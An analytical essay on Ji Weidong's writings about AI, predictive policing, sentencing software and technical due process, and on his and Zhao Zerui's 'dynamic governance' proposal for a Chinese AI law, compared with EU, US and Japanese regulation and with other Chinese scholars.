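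### Predicting crime and preventing harm

In his October 2020 essay, Ji argued that legal systems with otherwise opposite ideas of the rule of law had been growing more alike since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments everywhere gave more weight to security, and preventive thinking spread through the law. He gives the examples of police in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, who combined cameras, records of people's movements and AI predictions, and Chinese police, who used 5G networks in investigations and manhunts. He calls preventive policing an upgraded version of labelling theory, the idea in criminology that treating someone as a deviant helps make them one. He says it also "more or less" encourages a presumption of guilt.

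Some invented numbers show how this can happen even with good software. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of one million will commit a violent crime next year. A program correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 future offenders and 9,990 people who will do nothing, so the share of flagged people who are actually dangerous is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%$$

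An officer who hears that the program is "99% accurate" for innocent people may well assume that a flagged person is probably guilty, even though the odds are about eleven to one against guilt.

This warning is hard to reconcile with Ji's position in 2010, when he wanted law to prevent harm and was willing to base responsibility on the probability of harm. Police who question people because of their risk scores are doing something very close to that. The two positions are consistent if prevention applies only to people who have decided to create a danger. A court can order a factory to install a filter because its fumes may cause illness, and the owner can contest the measurements. Someone whom a program flags because of their neighbourhood or friends has made no such decision and can do nothing comparable to reduce the risk. Beck's view that every risk presupposes a decision would support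 this distinction, but Ji does not draw it in the essay.

### Software that restrains judges

Ji thinks digital systems can restrain those in power as well as strengthen them. *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (2021) describes how courts in Shandong province began using sentencing software in 2006, after a pilot in Zichuan District. The district court's president said that judges in rural, mountainous areas were often poorly qualified and abused their discretion, and that software would hold them to a common standard. The public had lost confidence in judges because of corruption, and some courts had produced two conflicting versions of the same judgment. Ji considers the effort to standardize sentencing worthwhile, but he wants judges to keep evaluating the evidence themselves, especially in criminal cases, where the particular facts matter most and are hardest for machines to handle.

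He also quotes his 1993 remark that imperial Chinese codes fixed punishments so minutely that their drafters would have written sentencing software if they had owned computers. This seems to conflict with his 2010 claim that traditional Chinese law treated the exception as the normal case. Both could be true, perhaps of different parts of the law, but he would need to say which part each claim describes.

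Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* summarises research by Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen, who surveyed roughly 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. They found that technology was helping courts clear backlogs and giving litigants cheaper ways to settle disputes. These findings don't show whether sentences became fairer.

In the sovereignty article, Ji explains the restraint by describing AI as essentially a system of rules built into software, whose rigidity keeps outsiders from interfering with a judgment. That description fits a program that adds six months to a sentence for a weapon and subtracts three for a confession, but not the neural networks in his argument about loss of control, whose rules nobody wrote. A court can get the restraint he wants from a rule-based program, but a neural network can bring in the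 black box problem, so the court's choice between them matters much more than he allows.

### Technical due process and the UN compact

Ji's remedy starts from procedure, as it did in 2010. Because computer code now carries out much of what legal procedure used to do, he wants "technical due process" for the code. This means asking who writes it, who can control the writers, whether they have to justify it in advance, and how anyone corrects it later. He also wants limits on digital surveillance and clear duties for internet intermediaries. For a health code, a city would publish the conditions for a red code before launching the app and give residents a quick appeal. It would also record every manual change with the name of the official who made it, which might have deterred the officials in Zhengzhou.

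Code inspection would work less well for a large neural network. Inspectors could read every line of its code and still not know why it refused someone a loan, because its decisions depend on billions of learned numbers. They could test its decisions on many similar applicants, or forbid its use where nobody can give reasons, but Ji doesn't discuss these options.

He also proposes that different AI systems check and balance one another. Suppose two systems each miss 10% of dangerous errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those errors get past both, but if they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, 10% still do. The unified foundation for Chinese models that Ji describes would make shared mistakes more likely. Separate systems under one ministry would not divide power much either.

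Finally, Ji thinks procedures need a basic consensus on values, and he looks for it in the UN's Global Digital Compact, which Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in 2021. Ji calls the compact a proposal for a new social contract against a Leviathan that combines sovereignty with algorithms. Ji himself co-chairs the board of the UN University's Global AI Network, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Ji Weidong*.

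Ji was writing before governments had agreed on the text of the Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact is not legally binding. It commits states to keep their surveillance laws in line with international law but creates no court or inspectorate to check that they do. Its provisions on AI have been put into practice the most. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, which is planned to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

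These bodies can spread knowledge about AI and give governments a place to talk, which may help with the loss of control that Ji fears. They do much less about the Algorithmic Leviathan, because the parties to the Compact are the states that would have to restrain themselves. Ji criticises Hobbes's contract because it binds individuals to one another but not the sovereign, and a person with a red code has no more standing under the Compact than under that contract. He concedes that it is still an open question how the digital rule of law could restrain such a state.

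## How would Ji have China legislate for AI?

Ji and Zhao Zerui, a researcher at Ji's institute, proposed a design for a Chinese AI law in *法律如何实现动态治理* (on how law can achieve dynamic governance), published in the journal *Academic Monthly* in March 2025. Ji and Zhao (2025) begin by observing that uncertainty about AI makes governments want to legislate and also makes their laws differ so much. A legislature that can't predict what a technology will do has to decide who will deal with the surprises, and countries have chosen differently.

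According to the article's abstract, the European Union relies on government to regulate risk, the United States relies on industry to govern itself, and Japan relies on government and companies working together through "soft law", or non-binding guidance. Ji and Zhao object that all three treat law as a tool for carrying out a static idea of governance. They think this encourages the conceit that government or the market can cope with AI's uncertainty alone. Their word for conceit, 自负, also appears in the Chinese title of Friedrich Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit*, an attack on central planning. If they meant the allusion, they were also criticizing Hayek, who trusted markets to handle what planners could not.

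Their alternative is "dynamic governance", in which many parties keep making decisions about AI risk as circumstances change. They want China's law to control uncertainty through democratic communication under "risk symmetry" instead of planned supervision.

### From a legal procedure to a shared risk

In the scheme set out in the abstract, the law first lays down procedures for communication, which press the government to remove asymmetries of risk from the market. The people with a stake in a particular use of AI can then discuss its risks on fair terms. They decide quickly and accountably, and they share the risk. The government has a major role, but mainly in making their discussions fair. In Ji's 2010 hearings, by contrast, officials made the decision.

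The abstract does not define risk symmetry or list the procedures. Symmetry could mean that everyone knows about the risks, or that those who collect the gains also bear the harm. Ji and Zhao probably want both, since their sequence ends in shared risk. But a legislature would need a duty to disclose for the first and rules on liability or insurance for the second.

An invented example shows how the sequence might work. A hospital wants to buy software to replace its radiologists in checking scans for lung cancer. Of the 10,000 patients it scans each year, 100 have cancer, and the radiologists miss 10 of them. The developer advertises that its software misses 5% of cancers. It knows, but has not told the hospital, that the software misses 20% on scans from older machines, the only kind the hospital has. The hospital expects missed cancers to fall from 10 to 5 a year, but they would double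 to 20.

Suppose the AI law forbids such a purchase until the health authority has confirmed that the developer disclosed its error rates for the machines in use. The authority has to ask for the figure, because hospitals will complain if it holds up their purchases. Once the developer discloses the 20% error rate, it meets with the managers, radiologists and patients' representatives. They agree to keep the radiologists and use the software as a second reader. If the software and the radiologists make mistakes independently, only 2 of the 100 cancers will be missed by both, though more healthy patients will get a false alarm. The minutes name the manager who approved the purchase and the doctor who can suspend use of the software, and the parties meet again after six months. The developer and the hospital both pay into an insurance policy for patients whose cancers are missed.

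The example also shows how the two meanings of symmetry differ. If the developer disclosed the 20% and the hospital kept to its original plan, everyone would be equally well informed, but the patients would still bear the harm.

A hospital is a favourable case, because one can list the people affected and bring their representatives together. A general-purpose language model may have hundreds of millions of users, and its misuse can harm people who have never used it. They can't all negotiate with the developer, so someone has to decide for them, and whoever does will closely resemble the regulator whom Ji and Zhao wanted to make less central. Ji and Zhao also want decisions to be agile, but each party that joins the discussion strengthens Zhang Kangzhi's objection that participation is too slow.

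### Why equal information may not produce agreement

Qi reports a survey by Paul Slovic in which lay people feared nuclear power far more than experts did and X-rays far less, which suggests how hard the discussion itself would be. Some of that gap comes from ignorance, which disclosure can reduce. But Qi also explains that the two groups measure different things. Experts usually multiply the size of a harm by its probability, as insurers do. Lay people also ask whether those exposed chose the risk and can control it, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether it falls on the weak or on the next generation. Suppose one diagnostic system misses ten cancers a year spread across all patients, and another misses ten a year that are all among migrant workers. By the experts' measure, both systems carry the same risk. A patient can understand these numbers and still object more to the second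 system, so explaining them again won't resolve the disagreement.

Lay people also make plain mistakes. They overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes, because they judge by how easily examples come to mind. Qi describes a comparison by the US Environmental Protection Agency, begun in the late 1980s, in which radioactive waste and nuclear accidents were among the public's greatest worries. The agency's experts listed neither. They were much more worried about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, both of which the public ranked at the bottom. The agency's policies and spending seemed to follow the public's priorities.

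Qi would have officials rely mainly on the experts' numbers and adjust them for the qualities that the public cares about. Ji and Zhao would need a rule of this kind for cases where the hospital's doctors and patients have all the facts and still disagree. In their abstract, they promise decisions for which people can be held accountable but don't say whose view prevails.

Zhang Xueyi, Zhou and Zheng, in *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析* (on measuring the public's sensitivity to values in AI), found that people in China ranked transparency first, followed by fair algorithms, job security and clear responsibility. A communication procedure could directly serve at least transparency and clear responsibility. However, information security attracted little attention, although Ji counts security holes among the main dangers of language models. If the participants set the agenda, they could easily leave that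 danger out.

Li and Li (2024) concluded in *人工智能公众风险感知的类型与演化* (on types of public AI risk perception) that political trust and the effectiveness of government also help shape how people perceive AI's risks. They analysed 4.3 million social media posts from around the world and found large regional differences in these perceptions. The same warning from a health authority may therefore calm people in one place and alarm them in another.

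Sometimes the people explaining a risk are at fault. Qi describes how two Chinese agencies tested Johnson & Johnson's baby products in 2009, after an American campaign group reported toxic substances in them. The agencies published conflicting results within two days and used different names for the same chemical. Neither released its main data or explained its methods. Many consumers stopped trusting the brand, and it's hard to call that irrational.

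### Are the foreign models really static?

The charge of being static fits the European Union's pace quite well. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. In between, ChatGPT appeared and lawmakers had to fit general-purpose models into a scheme they had designed for specific uses. *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), an article on the Act, also describes the Act's four levels of risk (prohibited, high, limited and minimal) as rigid, and attributes this to the attempt to regulate all AI risks uniformly.

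The Act's content is less static than Ji and Zhao suggest. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new statute. Developers of high-risk systems must tell the organisations using them how accurate the systems are and in what foreseeable circumstances they may endanger health, which should cover the 20% in the hospital example. Roughly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society had a say in the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, which shows a willingness to adapt but also supports Ji and Zhao's suspicion that the planners had misjudged. Ji and Zhao could fairly object that most of this information goes from developer to hospital, and that patients have little part in the decision.

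"Industry self-governance" was always a loose label for the United States, where injured people sue so readily, and it now fits even less well. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Ling and Ma (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (a comparison of AI governance models), still call the American approach that of a "night watchman", but besides regulators they compare courts and local experiments, which a choice between government and market leaves out.

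Ji and Zhao's description of Japan has held up best. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that asks companies to cooperate with government policy and contains no penalties. But their objection that one party tries to master uncertainty alone fits Japan worst, because they describe its model as cooperation between government and companies, so their complaint about Japan must be that it leaves out the public.

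Ling and Ma also include existing Chinese practice in their comparison, classing it with Britain's as "partner-style" supervision. Ji and Zhao's abstract instead compares three existing foreign systems with a Chinese law that has not been written yet. Any existing statute would look rigid in that comparison, because an unwritten law has no fixed definitions or deadlines.

### Who would make the government disclose?

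Ji and Zhao want the law to press the government to remove asymmetries *in the market*. This would be easy with the developer in the hospital example, because the health authority has no reason to protect the developer's secret. The abstract does not mention risks that the government creates or conceals, though Ji fears these most when he writes about the Algorithmic Leviathan.

Depositors in Henan faced this problem when officials turned their health codes red. Liang and Liu (2024), in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* (on perceptions of algorithmic risk in automated administration), analysed 9,328 posts about the affair on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Anger rose suddenly, and opinion leaders did most to spread it. Liang and Liu recommend clearer limits on algorithmic power and faster, more effective communication about risk, partly to prevent negative attitudes from forming. The second recommendation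 is misplaced here, or at least incomplete, because a prompt explanation would not have made the red codes acceptable.

Existing tools might help. China's regulations on open government information let people request documents and sue an agency that refuses. But agencies must withhold anything that may endanger social stability, which could easily include information about a health code used to prevent a protest. Since 2017 prosecutors have also been able to sue agencies that neglect their duties in fields such as pollution and food safety. People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the national legislature adopted a law on such public-interest litigation on 6 November 2026. The law would help here only if it covers the algorithms that agencies run themselves, and even then the prosecutors are part of the state too.

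Qi's 2009 proposal depends less on official goodwill. Qi argues that it doesn't work for government alone to publish risk information, because officials know too little or speak only after a danger has become a disaster. Qi would therefore have the law require companies to report risks regularly and give citizens and non-governmental organisations a right to publish what they find. This right would protect a doctor or journalist who revealed a fault in a city's software before the city admitted it. Ji and Zhao's scheme needs a similar right, because otherwise the government can decide which asymmetries to notice.

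A draft AI law that Chinese scholars circulated in March 2024 shows how legislators might write such duties. Under Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, providers must tell users about a system's limits and potential risks. People whose interests a system may significantly affect can ask for an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI and have it redone with human participation. These duties fall on AI providers, so a resident with a red code would benefit only if the city counted as a provider. The draft also has government lead, society coordinate and the public participate, a more traditional division of roles than Ji and Zhao's.

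### Two Chinese alternatives

The economist Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式 AI治理* (on distributed AI governance), shares Ji and Zhao's doubts about central control. Jiang argues that regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the people involved, have weaker incentives than developers and make rules more slowly than the technology changes. Jiang also notes that organisations issued at least 200 sets of AI ethics principles or frameworks between 2016 and mid-2022, with little practical result. Jiang instead proposes many voluntary communities of companies, users and technical bodies, each following rules that its members accept. Members would comply to keep their reputations and customers.

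Jiang's best example is Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant. In early 2025 its new user agreement gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable licence to whatever users uploaded or generated. Users protested. The government said nothing throughout, but Tencent revised the terms three times between 1 and 5 March. It confirmed that users kept their rights and turned off, by default, the use of their content to improve the model.

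Competition worked because Yuanbao's users could read the terms and leave within minutes. A patient can't inspect the hospital's software, and a job applicant rejected by an algorithm was never the developer's customer. Jiang partly allows for this by making transparency compulsory and giving authorised public bodies or researchers access to platform data. He largely agrees with Ji and Zhao on disclosure, but they disagree about what should happen afterwards. Jiang mostly trusts people to choose and bargain, whereas Ji and Zhao want a legal procedure that includes them in the decision. Jiang's approach is quicker and probably sufficient for chatbots' terms of service, but the use of software in hospitals requires the legal procedure.

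Sun's June 2026 essay rejects lists of risks as the basis for an AI law. Sun would instead organise the law around whether a system's capability and judgement match the task it performs. A system that acts skilfully but judges badly may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital. Medical software should be able to explain its findings and remain accurate for other populations and at other hospitals. Systems used in medicine and driving would have to meet strict standards for both capability and judgement. In media and industry, efficiency could come first, within limits set by copyright, truthfulness and labour protection.

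Sun's complaint that people imagine AI's risks arriving all at once rests on probability: several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them alone. This is correct, but a regulator has to worry about *any* of them happening. With five independent risks of 10% each, the chance of all five is one in 100,000, while the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Ji and Zhao disagree with Sun less than the essay's hostility to "risk anxiety" suggests, because they don't want a fixed list either. Sun's test would even give the people in the hospital meeting something useful to discuss, namely whether the software stays accurate on their scanners. The main difference is that Sun leaves the match to legal categories and technical tests, while Ji and Zhao want the people affected to help judge it. A test can establish that software misses 20% of cancers, but patients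 should have a say in whether shorter queues make that acceptable.

### Where the legislation stands

China still has no national law devoted to AI. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that the country intended to legislate faster. After a National Development and Reform Commission press conference on 3 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation.

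Meanwhile, the government regulates AI piece by piece. It issued interim rules on generative AI in 2023 and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which legislators reviewed in August 2026, has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (on trust as the purpose of AI legislation), complains that such scattered rules leave gaps and overlaps, and wants a single law whose central purpose is to build trust.

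A single law might not follow Ji and Zhao's proposals. Even if it included duties to communicate about risk, legislators would not necessarily have taken them from the 2025 article, because the scholars' draft included duties to inform users a year earlier. Xu Lei (2026), in *实验主义治理* (on experimentalist AI governance), also calls for channels of communication and public participation, but with government coordinating and companies leading.
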